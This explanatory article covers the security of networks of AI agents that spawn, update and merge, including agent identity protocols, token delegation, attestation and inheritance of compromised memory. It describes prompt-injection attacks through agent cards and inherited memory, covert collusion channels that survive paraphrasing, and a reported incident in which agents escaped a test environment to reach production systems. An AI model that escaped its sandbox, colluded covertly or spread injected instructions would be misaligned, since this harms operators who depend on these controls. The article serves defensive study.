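# Cybersecurity for Networks of AI Agents That Spawn, Update and Merge

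## What it means for agents to spawn, update and merge

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can use tools and act on the results. To fix a bug, for example, an agent opens the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Many agents can also start other agents, give them part of the work and collect what they produce. They exchange messages, program code, notes and, in some proposals, the numbers that make up a model. Each of these exchanges can spread a compromise (an attacker's control over what an agent does) from one agent to another. The cybersecurity of agent networks is largely the study of how this happens and how to stop it.

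### The parts of an agent

Six parts of an agent matter for its security. The weights are the learned numbers that define the language model. For most commercial models, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the agent calls the model over the network. The harness is the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and stores its files. The context is the text the model uses to choose its next action. The agent also writes memory files, which the harness loads into the context in later sessions. Tools are the actions the agent can take, such as running a command or sending an email, and credentials are the keys and passwords that let it take those actions on other systems.

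Nearly everything that influences an agent passes through its context. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) describes how, before each step, the harness combines the agent's instructions, relevant files and retrieved history, then calls the model. An attacker who can insert a sentence into any of these sources may be able to steer the agent's next action.

Spawning is when an existing agent, the parent, creates a new running agent, the child. The child is rarely an exact duplicate. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a child by default runs on the parent's model, with the parent's permissions and all but a few of its tools, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. It does not get the parent's conversation. Its own context starts with its instructions, some facts about its surroundings and, for most types of child, the project's file of standing instructions. OpenClaw,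 an open-source personal agent, also runs a child on the parent's model by default. Its documentation says the child starts with an isolated context unless the parent asks to fork its own. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes a shared set of logins that every agent can fall back on, with no setting to block an agent's access to them.

So a typical child agent in 2026 has the same weights and harness as its parent, most of the same tools, often the same credentials, and a fresh context. The first benefit Anthropic lists for the fresh context is that it keeps a side task's search results and logs from filling the main conversation. The fresh context also gives some protection, though that isn't its purpose.

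### Which of this already happens

Spawning is already common. Claude Code ships with several types of child agent and decides when to delegate to one. OpenClaw lets child agents spawn their own children, by default to a depth of five. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* gives developers on its cloud platform child agents to build with, each with its own isolated storage.

Updating means changing an existing agent's instructions, code, memory files or weights. Much of this is routine and easy to overlook. Claude Code watches the folders that hold its children's definitions and, within seconds of an edit, uses the new version for the next child. A child with persistent memory keeps notes, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main notes file into its instructions the next time it runs. Anyone who can write to these files can change the next agent. Updates to weights are rarer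 and more involved, and they mostly come as new releases from the model's developer.

Merging means combining the memories or weights of several agents into one. Agents already merge memories informally. A parent agent's context holds the summaries from all its children, and Anthropic recommends keeping a child's notes where a team can share them through version control, so that lessons from many sessions can accumulate. Developers also merge weights, but offline. They arithmetically combine several fine-tuned versions of one base model, often using task vectors (the differences between each fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's), and test the result before anyone runs it.

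Agents that exchange weights while they work are mostly a projection. In *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) describe agents from different organisations that improve together by sharing fine-tuning updates. The researchers worry that a distorted reward signal in one organisation would spread to all the others through the shared training. Their position paper presents this attack as a hypothetical scenario and does not test it experimentally.

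Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes the full cycle in a future company. A central AI, "mega-Sundar" (after Google's chief executive), constantly spawns specialised distilled copies, which are smaller models trained to imitate it. It then reabsorbs what they have learned through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its weights. The essay is about efficiency, and Patel claims only 25% confidence that it roughly describes how such firms will work. The design is still alarming from a security standpoint, because every deployed copy has a way to write to the single model that runs the firm.

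### How agents differ from ordinary servers

Companies have cloned servers, pushed out updates and merged databases for decades. Much of what they learned still applies, but some of it rests on assumptions that don't hold for agents.

The most basic of these is the line between instructions and data. In ordinary software, an injection bug lets a stranger's input run as a command, and a programmer can usually fix it by restoring the boundary between the two. Schroeder de Witt (2025) points out in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents reason over free text, which has no such typed boundary. The result is prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user. The paper distinguishes direct attacks, in which the person at the keyboard types the hostile text, from indirect ones, in which the text sits in a document or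 web page that the agent reads. Harnesses mark which part of the context came from the user, and developers train models to respect the marking. These measures make attacks succeed less often but don't reliably prevent them. Indirect attacks are the greater worry in a network, because each agent's output is another agent's input.

Copies also fail together because they share weaknesses. Suppose that a hostile message has a 1% chance of taking over any given agent, and that it reaches a hundred agents. If their weaknesses were independent, there would be a 63% chance of losing at least one agent and almost no chance of losing ten. If all hundred run on the same weights with the same instructions, there is closer to a 1% chance of losing all of them. The expected loss is one agent in both cases, but only in the second is the attack likely enough to matter as a threat to the whole network. Real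 copies fall somewhere between the two, because their contexts differ and their outputs are partly random. Cai and colleagues note a related weakness in short-lived worker agents. Each worker starts from the same prepared prompt, so one bad prompt or malicious skill (a file of task instructions that an agent loads) corrupts every worker in that role.

Using models from different companies probably helps security, though less than one might hope. Ko and colleagues cite work in which an automated search found a single string of characters that broke the safety training of many models, and the attacks carried over between ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Those were earlier generations of the models, so the result shows that attacks can transfer but is weak evidence of how often they do now.

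Agents also make identity harder to manage. Certificates, access lists and firewalls work well when an administrator sets up each user and service before it goes live. But other software creates agents while the system is running, and they may be gone a minute later without anyone having looked at them. Schroeder de Witt reports that most deployments let agents use the credentials of a human user or a service account. If forty agents share an account and one deletes a file, the log shows only that the account did it, so nobody can tell which agent was responsible. The problem is worse between organisations, which often have no common authority to identify each other's agents.

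### Multi-agent security

A workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, introduced multi-agent security as a field in 2023, and Schroeder de Witt's paper gives it a working definition. A multi-agent system, on this account, is a network of two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact either by messages or by changing an environment they share. Multi-agent security is the study of the security problems of such systems. The definition takes in five things:

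- threats that arise or grow through the agents' interaction;
- defences, methods of detection and governance;
- the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination;
- the design of protocols and environments in which agents can cooperate safely;
- the places where agents deal with people and institutions.

The words about shared environments matter in practice. Two agents that never exchange a message still interact if both write to the same folder.

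The definition rests on a claim that one cannot secure a network by securing its agents one at a time. The paper's clearest evidence is a 2024 experiment in which Jones and colleagues tried to get models to write vulnerable code. Claude 3 Opus was capable but tended to refuse, while Llama 2 70B, whose safety training had already been broken, could not write the code well. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the experimenters gave Claude the difficult but innocent-looking parts and Llama the rest, they succeeded 43% of the time. A check on each agent's share of the work can therefore miss harm in the combined result. This reasoning does not depend on the models' age or on Llama's broken safety training.

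Schroeder de Witt distinguishes two kinds of drawbacks to defences. One is a security-utility trade-off, in which a protection makes the system worse at its job. For example, agents can hide secret messages in innocent wording, and one experiment tried to prevent this by paraphrasing everything they sent to each other. It used ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together, on fifty attempts at building small games. Without paraphrasing, 15 attempts passed. With it, 4 passed, and a more careful version that took the context into account managed 3. The sample is small, but a fall from 15 to 4 is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the hidden channels also survived the paraphrasing.

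A security-security trade-off arises when two protections interfere with each other. The paper's discussion of secret collusion seems to include a good example. Several proposals for governing agents would give them cryptographic keys to prove their identities. Colluding agents could use the same keys to authenticate their hidden messages, making it harder for an investigator to expose them by inserting a false one.

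The paper states that many of the threats it lists are predictions. The structure of these networks makes the attacks possible, but few people have carried them out yet.

### One parent and 84 descendants

All the exchanges described below use the same example. A software company tells an agent to move a large body of code to a new library. The agent splits the job in four and spawns a child for each part. Each child spawns four more, and each of those spawns another four, which makes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents. They also talk to outside peers, which are agents that other people run, such as one that answers questions for the library's makers. When a child finishes, it sends its parent a report on what it did, memories worth keeping, and adapter weights, which are small sets of weights added to a model to adjust its behaviour.

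Most of this is possible now, though the adapter weights are speculative. As of September 2026, OpenClaw's defaults allow each agent five active children and a tree five levels deep, so four children and three levels are within the limits. Only eight children can run at once, however, and the rest must wait. Results in OpenClaw also pass up one level at a time, with each parent summarizing what its own children reported.

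| Position in the tree | Number of agents | Agents below each one | Agents above each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 84 | 0 |
| First level | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| Second level | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Third level | 64 | 0 | 3 |

A compromise at the top can in principle reach every agent beneath it. However, an attack is most likely to get in at the bottom, where 64 of the 85 agents sit and do most of the reading of outside material. An agent there has no others below it, so it can do harm only upwards, through what it returns, or sideways, through shared files, shared credentials and messages. An agent picked at random has, on average, 2.7 agents above it and the same number below, so what comes back up the tree deserves as much suspicion as what goes down.

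A threat model sets out what an attacker can do at the start and what the defender is trying to protect. Here the attacker already controls one agent, whether through a prompt injection on a web page, a malicious skill or a dishonest peer. The attacker can read that agent's context and memory files, use its tools and credentials, and write anything the agent could write, including its report to its parent. The attacker does not yet control any other agent, the harness code or the hardware. Cai and colleagues start from the same position because researchers have studied how attackers break into single agents far more than what they do next. They found in tests on OpenClaw that flaws in what a child agent inherits were enough to spread an attack from parent to child.

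The damage then depends on the attacker's reach, meaning every agent, file, credential and set of weights that the attacker can read, alter or set to work through the first agent. Schroeder de Witt proposes two measures that fit the tree well, the attacker's position in the network and the radius over which its influence spreads. If several agents are compromised, the paper follows the usual pessimistic assumption in computer security and treats them as one adversary with all their powers combined. An agent that pursues a badly specified goal can do the same damage without a human attacker. Shutting down the first agent does not end the attacker's reach. The company can revoke a stolen password, but the thief still has any data copied before then.

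## How an agent proves who it is and what it may do

Suppose one of the 64 agents at the bottom of the tree comes across a function that the new library no longer has. It wants to ask the library makers' agent about the function and send that agent a piece of the company's code. It first has to find the makers' agent, check that it has reached the right one, and prove its own identity. The makers' agent then has to decide which of its requests to accept. Each step uses a different mechanism, and an attacker who can't break one may still get past another.

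### Finding the other agent

The main standard for exchanges like this is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google contributed to the Linux Foundation and which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. An agent that uses A2A publishes an Agent Card, a small file at a fixed path on its web domain. The card lists the agent's name and skills, the address for requests and the login methods the agent accepts. Agents can also look for cards in a registry. API Evangelist (2026), which built one, notes that A2A's documentation lists curated registries as one of three proper ways to find cards. There is no standard registry, so each company has to choose or build its own.

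A false card can do a lot of damage, because agents use cards to decide where to send their work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) relays two attacks that Palo Alto Networks described. In shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so the company's code goes to a stranger. In context poisoning, the attacker hides a prompt injection in the card's descriptions or examples. The reading agent's harness then loads the injection into the context, which can compromise the agent before it sends anything.

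A signature lets a reader detect changes to the card. The publisher first puts the card into a canonical form, with fixed field order and spacing, because two files with the same content can otherwise differ in their bytes. It then signs the result with its private key. The reader puts its copy into the same form and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The check fails if even one character of the address has changed. Signing is optional in A2A. AG2 is a framework for building agents, and its *card signing* documentation describes a verifier that checks every card a client takes in, including cards from a registry or a file on disk.

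However, the signature doesn't show who owns the key. Its header can name a web address from which to fetch the public key, so an attacker can write a false card, sign it with their own key and point the reader to that key, and the check will pass. The reader needs some independent way to know which keys or domains belong to the library's makers. AGNTCY, an open-source project for agent infrastructure, describes one in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). It wraps the card in a "badge", a credential that an issuer signs and publishes. A reader who trusts the issuer can then trace the card to the organisation behind it, but AGNTCY acknowledges that whether to trust the issuer is a separate decision.

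### Checking keys

The agent then uses TLS, as most web traffic does, to connect to the address on the card. The server presents a certificate that ties its public key to a domain name, then proves that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the connecting agent does the same, so each side knows the other's public key.

TLS protects one connection at a time. If a request passes through a gateway that ends the connection and opens a new one, the makers' agent learns only the gateway's key. A signed challenge works even then. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the verifying agent sends a nonce, a random value it hasn't used before. The other agent puts the nonce and its credentials into a message and signs the whole message with its private key. The verifier looks up the public key, checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it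 sent, so that nobody can replay an old answer. It then checks that it trusts each credential's issuer, that each credential belongs to this agent, and that none has expired.

The signed message should also name the verifier. Otherwise a dishonest agent could forward a challenge it received to an honest agent and present the honest agent's answer as its own.

A successful check shows that the other side can use a particular private key. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a TLS certificate doesn't show who built an agent, what code it runs or who authorised its deployment. The paper proposes an identity card with separately signed parts for the developer, the code package, the operator and the deployment. An attacker who took over the operator's deployment then couldn't pass it off as another developer's agent. This is a position paper and reports no measurements.

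### Checking permissions

The makers' agent has now identified the key and has to decide what its holder may do. It might answer anyone's questions but show unreleased documentation only to partners. A2A requires a permission check on every operation. An agent that asks for a list of tasks must get only those it is allowed to see. Ghumare adds that it should get the same answer for a task that doesn't exist as for one it isn't allowed to see, because different answers would let it discover other people's tasks by guessing.

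A2A leaves the rules behind these checks to each agent's developers. AGNTCY points out that even clear rules are hard to apply, because an A2A request has no field for the requested operation and the receiving agent has to work it out from free text. A check may then depend on how a language model reads a message that an attacker wrote. A call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to reach tools, contains the tool's name, so ordinary software can compare it with a list. AGNTCY suggests that A2A callers declare the operation in a separate field, and that receivers use the declaration only to narrow what the caller could already do. As of August 2026, nobody had registered an extension for this.

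If an agent finds out halfway through a task that it needs a permission it doesn't have, A2A 1.0 lets it pause the task and ask. If the agent that gave it the task can't decide, that agent can pause its own task and pass the request up. In the example, a request from the bottom of the tree could climb through three agents before it reached a person. The credential should come back through a separate channel so that the agents in between can't read it. The specification deliberately doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. By default, an agent can't assume that the permission holds for the next message about the same task.

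According to AGNTCY, systems today can enforce standing authority, such as a list of tools that an agent may use whatever its current task, but permissions that end with the task would be better. It cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems while trying to solve a security benchmark. The incident only partly supports this argument, because the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and narrower permissions don't stop an agent that can bypass the permission check. Narrower permissions might still have limited what the agents could reach afterwards.

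*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) formalizes the general point that neither an agent's proven identity nor a power delegated to it implies that a particular request is allowed. An agent with the right to edit a repository might ask to delete its main branch, and whether to allow this could depend on the branch, the time and the current version of the policy. The paper's prototype lets an agent prove that its request satisfies a policy without revealing the private facts on which the policy depends. The formal model also covers the circumstances of the request, such as the state of the resource, but the prototype doesn't yet.

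### OAuth, SPIFFE and decentralised identifiers

OAuth is the system behind the buttons that let one website use an account on another. An authorisation server issues an access token, which grants its holder certain permissions for a limited time. This suits a single company, but between companies someone traditionally has to register each agent with each partner's server and exchange a secret. A newer method lets an agent use a web address as its identifier and publish its public keys there. The method is still a draft, but MCP's July 2026 specification recommends it for agents that haven't registered beforehand.

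When an agent exchanges its OAuth token for a new one to give to another agent, the new token can record the history of the delegation, because OAuth's token-exchange standard has an optional field that can hold a whole chain of acting parties. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, therefore goes too far in saying that OAuth loses this history. But Prakash is right that the holder of an ordinary OAuth token can't narrow its permissions without going back to the server.

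SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives identities to running software. A service in the company's own infrastructure inspects the process requesting an identity, checks which container or machine it runs on, and issues a short-lived certificate or token. Prakash reports that Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production, but considers it too slow and heavy for agents that live for minutes. Prakash gives no measurements of the delay. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) judge SPIFFE and a related standard to be the most mature option for authenticating agents. A more basic problem is that a harness may run twenty child agents inside one process, and SPIFFE would then give them all the same identity.

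A decentralised identifier (DID) is an identifier that its owner can create without anyone's permission. The owner generates a pair of keys and publishes a document, often on a blockchain, that links the identifier to the public key. Other parties can then issue signed credentials about that identifier. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that only DIDs suit software that people can fork, clone and retire at machine speed, across platforms that don't trust each other. But attackers can create DIDs just as freely. Xu and colleagues estimate that registering one on the Ethereum blockchain costs 88 cents, so a thousand false identities would cost less than $900. A stranger's DID is therefore of little use until a trusted party has vouched for it, and whoever checks it must still decide which parties to trust.

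| | OAuth access token | SPIFFE identity | Decentralised identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | An authorisation server that the resource's owner trusts | A service in the operator's own infrastructure | The owner creates the identifier, and outside issuers add signed credentials |
| How it ends | It expires, or the server revokes it or refuses to renew it | It expires, and the service stops renewing it | The owner removes the key from the published document, or issuers revoke their credentials |
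| What it proves | The server granted these permissions | A process that passed the service's checks holds this key | The holder controls this key, and issuers have made certain claims about it |
| What it leaves open | Who is presenting the token, unless the server has tied it to a key | What permissions the agent has, and what it will do | Whether the issuers deserve trust |

According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed passwords for software.

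### Copies that share a key

A signature depends only on the message and the private key. If two copies of an agent hold the same key, their signatures are equally valid, and no mathematical test can show which copy signed. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure that only one copy of an agent is running unless the agent is tied to particular hardware.

Each agent in the tree needs its own key. If all 85 shared one, the makers' agent would treat them as a single customer, and if one of them leaked the key, the company would have to revoke it and stop all 85. With separate keys, the company can revoke one agent's key, along with the keys of any descendants it created. Since most child agents live for minutes, their keys can expire after minutes too.

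In Prakash's protocol, the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), the parent generates a pair of keys for each short-lived child, uses the public key as the child's identifier, and issues a token that typically expires after a few minutes. Having the parent generate the keys seems unwise, because it can keep the child's private key and later sign in the child's name. It would be safer for the child to generate its own keys and send only the public one to the parent. The child should do this after it has started running, because if the company saves an agent's state and starts two copies from it, both copies have whatever keys were in memory.

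A security chip can help because it can sign with a private key without releasing it, so someone who copies the agent's files doesn't get the key. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, proposes that a protected long-term key authorise a temporary key for each session. An attacker who controls the running agent can still use the chip to sign, but only until the agent is shut down.

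Separate keys also don't make agents independent of each other. If the company let the 85 agents vote on whether a change was safe, one attacker who had compromised many of them would cast many properly signed votes.

### How long a stolen credential works

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A thief can use one until it expires or the company revokes it. If a token lasts for time L and is stolen at age a, the thief has L − a left. This averages L/2 when theft is equally likely at any age. The table compares two common choices for the 85 agents and shows what happens if the company notices each theft and revokes the token after 20 minutes.

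| Lifetime | Longest use by the thief | Average use | Average use with revocation after 20 minutes | Renewals per hour for 85 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 17 minutes | 85 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 1,020 |

Revoking the one-hour token helps fairly little, and revoking the five-minute token doesn't help at all because it always expires before the revocation takes effect. For this reason, AIP's design favors tokens that last under an hour over a system for revoking them. An AIP identity can name a list of revoked keys, but neither of Prakash's implementations enforces checks of that list.

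Five minutes is still a long time for software. In one of Prakash's tests, an agent took 2.7 seconds on average to pass a task to another agent and get a result, including two calls to a language model. At that pace, an attacker could complete about 109 exchanges in five minutes and 1,300 in an hour. A script that didn't need a language model could complete far more.

Even 1,020 renewals an hour is a light load for a server. The main drawback of short lifetimes is that all 85 agents depend on the issuing service. If it fails, they all lose access within five minutes. Clock differences are a smaller problem. A verifier that tolerates a one-minute difference adds a minute to every lifetime, which extends a five-minute lifetime by a fifth.

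Short token lifetimes help only against a thief who has the token and nothing else. An attacker who still controls the agent can request a new token every five minutes, just as the agent would. To make a copied token useless on its own, a service can tie it to a private key and require a fresh signature with every request. AGNTCY looks up the agent's permissions at each call, so a change can take effect on the next call without waiting for any token to expire.

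### What attestation measures

None of these checks shows that an agent runs the software its owner claims. Attestation tries to show this with signed evidence, from hardware or a trusted service, about what software is running. In a typical design, before starting each piece of software, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. A security chip records the hashes and, on request, signs them together with the verifier's nonce, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. The verifier compares the hashes with those of approved versions.

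Attestation can cover the harness's code and, if the company runs the model itself, the weights. Existing systems often measure less. Ramil and colleagues note that SPIFFE checks the machine or container an agent runs on, but not the model's weights. A company that calls a commercial model over the network can't measure the weights, so it has to take the developer's word for them unless the developer offers its own attestation.

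Ramil and colleagues leave trusted hardware out of their own framework so that more systems can use it. Instead, they compare an agent's behaviour over time with that of the model it is supposed to run. This is weaker evidence because an agent's behaviour varies with its context even when the weights stay the same, and a model with a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition) would seem normal until that condition arose.

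The most serious omission is the context. A prompt injection changes neither the code nor the weights, so every hash stays correct while the agent follows an attacker's instructions. An attested harness could also hash the context, but the verifier would have no known good hash to compare it with, because nearly every context is new. The verifier would have to read the text and judge whether it contained hostile instructions. That would expose the company's private data, and no one knows how to make such judgements reliably.

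Xu and colleagues claim that AgentDID can verify an agent's state at the moment of an interaction. To test readiness, the verifier sets a small task with a time limit, such as summarising a passage, fetching the date with one tool and hashing the passage with another. To test context, each side hashes its own record of the conversation. The agent under test signs and sends its hash, and the verifier checks that the two hashes match.

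The context check can detect an honest fault, such as a server that restarted and lost part of the conversation, and Xu and colleagues give this as its purpose. But an attacker who controls the agent can also pass the check, because the agent has its own signing key and can compute the right hash from the real conversation. This undermines their argument that such an attacker could pass with a false context only by forging a signature or finding two contexts with the same hash. Suppose that the makers' agent has exchanged ten messages with the company's agent and then reads a web page with a hostile instruction. Its record of the ten messages is still correct, so it passes the check while it acts on the instruction. The readiness task has a similar weakness, since an agent could get another agent to do it.

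The experiments measured speed and cost, not resistance to attack. The full procedure took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or fifty pairs ran it at the same time. The identity check took 6.5 of those seconds, mostly waiting for the blockchain, and the readiness task took about as long. The procedure is fast enough for a first meeting with an outside peer but far too slow to repeat before every message.

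### Passing on a narrower permission

A child agent should usually have fewer powers than its parent. The harness can limit a child's tools by its role, but an outside service can't rely on a harness it doesn't control. The service needs a credential that enforces attenuation, meaning that whoever passes on a permission can narrow it but never widen it.

Macaroons, a kind of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, do this with a standard cryptographic function called HMAC. HMAC takes a key and a message and produces a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The service that issues the token starts with a secret key and an identifier for the token:

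s₀ = HMAC(key, id)

Each restriction then produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, restrictionᵢ)

Suppose the company's code server gives the top agent the identifier and s₀. To delegate, the top agent adds the restriction "payments folder only", computes s₁ and gives its child the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. This first-level child adds "read only" in the same way, computes s₂ and passes the new token to a child of its own. When that child makes a request, the server starts from its secret key and the identifier and recomputes s₀, s₁ and s₂. If its s₂ matches the one in the token, the server checks that the request obeys both restrictions.

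The second-level child can add a third restriction, because it has s₂ and so can compute s₃. To remove "read only", it would need a token that ends in s₁. Its token doesn't contain s₁, and nobody can recover s₁ from s₂, because that would mean working back from an HMAC code to its key. If the child deletes "read only" from the token, the server computes a code that doesn't match s₂.

This protection applies to the token rather than to the agent that holds it. If the first-level child leaves its own token in a shared folder, the second-level child can pick it up and write to the code after all. Prakash also points out that anyone who checks a macaroon needs the secret key and can therefore forge one. That is harmless when the code server checks tokens it issued itself, but unacceptable if the library's makers have to check tokens that the company issued.

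### AIP's design and measurements

AIP avoids this problem by using public-key signatures, which anyone can check and only the key's holder can make. For chains of several agents, it uses an existing token format called Biscuit. The person or system that starts the work creates the token's first block, which sets the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block that names the recipient, narrows the permissions and gives a reason. When the work is finished, the last agent can add a block with a hash of its result and the cost. A verifier rejects a token if any block allows more than an earlier one.

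The default maximum is three delegations, which is just enough to reach the bottom of the example's tree. An agent there couldn't pass any of its authority on to the library makers' agent unless the company raised the limit. The spending limit applies to each token separately, and the verifier doesn't keep a running total. Prakash leaves that to the surrounding software. If a top agent has a $5 limit and each of its 84 descendants gets the same limit, together they can spend $425.

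The checks are fast. In the Python version, a token with three delegations is 1,512 bytes, and verifying it takes about a third of a millisecond. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP accounted for 2.35 of the 2,749 milliseconds a delegation took, or 0.086%. These tests ran on one computer, so the figures exclude the delays of a real network. Even so, the added time is clearly too small to justify agents going without cryptography.

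Prakash also ran 600 simulated attacks and reports that AIP stopped all of them, while ordinary signed tokens stopped 67%. But these were six tests, each run a hundred times, and the two that ordinary tokens failed were breaches of AIP's own rules on the number of delegations and the stated reason. Any text that isn't empty satisfies the rule on reasons. The results show that the software follows its specification, but not how well it would resist an attacker looking for a flaw that Prakash hadn't thought of.

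Prakash acknowledges several threats that AIP can't prevent, including agents that misuse the permissions they have, agents that collude, and false reports of results. But Prakash seems too optimistic about what happens if an attacker takes over the website that hosts an agent's identity document. Prakash expects the document's signature to expose a forgery, which works if the verifier already knows the agent's real key. A verifier making contact for the first time takes the key from the document, so the attacker can insert a new key and sign the document with it.

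### The state of the standards

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the standards in April 2026 and found none that covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement. Standards for authentication were the most mature, while those for chains of delegation were among the least. By then, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, in February, and had published a concept paper on agent identity. The paper listed five areas of focus but gave no implementation guidance.

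More detailed proposals have come through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Prakash counts four drafts on agent identity from early 2026, one of which had only a placeholder for its discussion of security. *A2A Trust* (Trujillo, 2026), an IETF draft from September 2026, comes closest to the problem of spawning. It adds an "Agent Spawn" record to A2A and sets out a sequence of checks on a newly spawned agent, a limit on its permissions and requirements for audit logs. Anyone can submit a draft like this, and it lapses after six months unless renewed, so publication doesn't show that anyone has adopted it.

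A2A is finished enough to use but has had little independent scrutiny. According to *A2A Protocol*, a privately run wiki page, nobody had published a formal-methods review of version 1.0 by mid-2026. Such a review would use mathematical proof to look for sequences of messages that break the protocol's security.

### When a genuine peer is compromised

Suppose everything described so far works. The company's agent has found the real card of the library makers' agent, both sides have proved they hold the right keys, and all the permissions are correct. But an hour earlier, the makers' agent read a bug report containing a prompt injection, and it now recommends that the company add a malicious package to its code. The reply is properly signed, because it came from the agent the company meant to reach.

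The checks are still useful because they keep out strangers, limit what the makers' agent can do on the company's systems, and show the company afterwards where the bad advice came from. But they can't show that the advice is good. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández similarly distinguish evidence of who an agent is, evidence that its request is allowed, and evidence of what it then did, none of which can replace the others. A peer that lacks permission to do something may also persuade an agent that has permission to do it on the peer's behalf, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem.

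Authentication could even make things worse if a harness or model gives more weight to instructions from a verified peer. The company's agents should treat a message from such a peer like a web page from the same source. They can use the information in it, but a valid signature is no reason to follow its instructions.

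## What a spawned agent inherits from its parent

A child agent has less protection against its parent than against an outside peer. The parent writes the child's task, and the harness supplies the tools, the credentials and sometimes the parent's whole conversation. If an attacker has compromised the parent, any of these can spread the compromise to the child. Cai and colleagues studied this handover by listing the guarantees a secure system would need and then breaking each one on OpenClaw.

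### A model of spawning

The model is a tree with one agent, a₀, at the top. Every other agent has exactly one parent. Each agent a has a role, ρ(a), such as planning or retrieval, and a set of capabilities, κ(a), such as spawning children, stopping them or talking to the user. A role r determines the set of tools and outside services, τ(r), that the agent should have. The agent's memory, m(a), includes its conversation and its stored notes.

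A child agent inherits everything in its parent's memory (full inheritance), a selection of it (partial inheritance) or nothing. Children also differ in how they work. A task-oriented child does one job, reports back and keeps nothing for the next job. A session-based child holds a conversation with the user or its parent over many turns.

A secure system must then keep three rules:

- **Memory:** a child b of agent a inherits no more than its mode allows. In symbols, m(b) ⊆ m(a) for full inheritance, where ⊆ means "contains nothing outside". For partial inheritance, m(b) ⊆ σ(a,b), where σ(a,b) is the selection the parent specified. For the third mode, m(b) is empty.
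- **Tools:** a child can use only what its role calls for, so Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)).
- **Termination:** an agent may stop another only if it has the capability to stop agents and is either the other agent's parent or a₀.

In the 85-agent migration, an agent at the bottom might inherit the style guide for its folder and have tools to edit and test that folder. Only its parent and the top agent could stop it.

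The memory rule only makes sense at the moment of spawning, because an agent whose memory stayed empty couldn't store its task. The rule limits how much text a child inherits, but not how dangerous that text is. A system with full inheritance can satisfy the rule and still copy a prompt injection into every child.

### Copied memory

Suppose a hostile instruction has entered the top agent's memory. If every spawn copies the parent's whole memory, the instruction reaches all 84 descendants. Selective copying helps more the deeper the tree is. If each spawn independently passes the instruction on with probability p, the expected number of descendants that receive it is

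4p + 16p² + 64p³

This comes to 84 when p is 1, 14 when p is 0.5, and 0.6 when p is 0.1. Agents that share a model tend to fail together, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

To demonstrate the copying, Cai and colleagues ran OpenClaw in a container and connected it to a Discord chat server. They kept most of the default settings but turned on command-line access. They gave the main agent a rule to read a particular file and report its contents whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". The main agent then spawned a child whose only job was to tell jokes about history. The experimenters changed the file and sent the child a message containing the keyword, and the child reported the new contents. The child can't have found the new contents in its parent's old conversation, so it must have followed the inherited rule.

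Cai and colleagues' experiment shows that instructions pass from parent to child. They also conclude that the inheritance is "live", but their evidence doesn't establish this, because a child with a frozen copy of the rule would have done the same thing. The experiment doesn't measure how often a child would obey a malicious rule, since the one it tested was harmless and set by the experimenters themselves.

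In May 2026, OpenClaw cut the files a child receives by default to two: one with standing instructions and one with notes on tools. The child no longer receives files with memories and facts about the user. Most children also start without the parent's conversation, but OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference* says that a child attached to a chat thread gets a copy of it by default, unless the spawning agent asks for a clean start or the operator changes the setting.

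The joke-telling child was a session-based agent on Discord, which in May was the only chat service where OpenClaw supported children attached to threads. The child was therefore probably attached to a thread, and the copying that Cai and colleagues exploited is probably still the default in the setting where they found it. But OpenClaw now puts the child's own task in a marked message after the copied conversation and treats older task messages as background. The marking may help the model distinguish its task from its parent's, but the model still has to follow it.

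### Filtering memory by role

Cai and colleagues propose that the harness filter what it copies. It would divide the parent's memory into segments and give each segment a sensitivity label, such as public, task-local or privileged. Each role would have a clearance on the same scale. At spawn, the child would get only the segments at or below its clearance:

m(b) = all segments s in m(a) with label(s) ≤ clearance(ρ(b))

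In the Discord experiment, the popcorn rule would carry the label "task-local". The joke-telling child would have a lower clearance, so it would never receive the rule.

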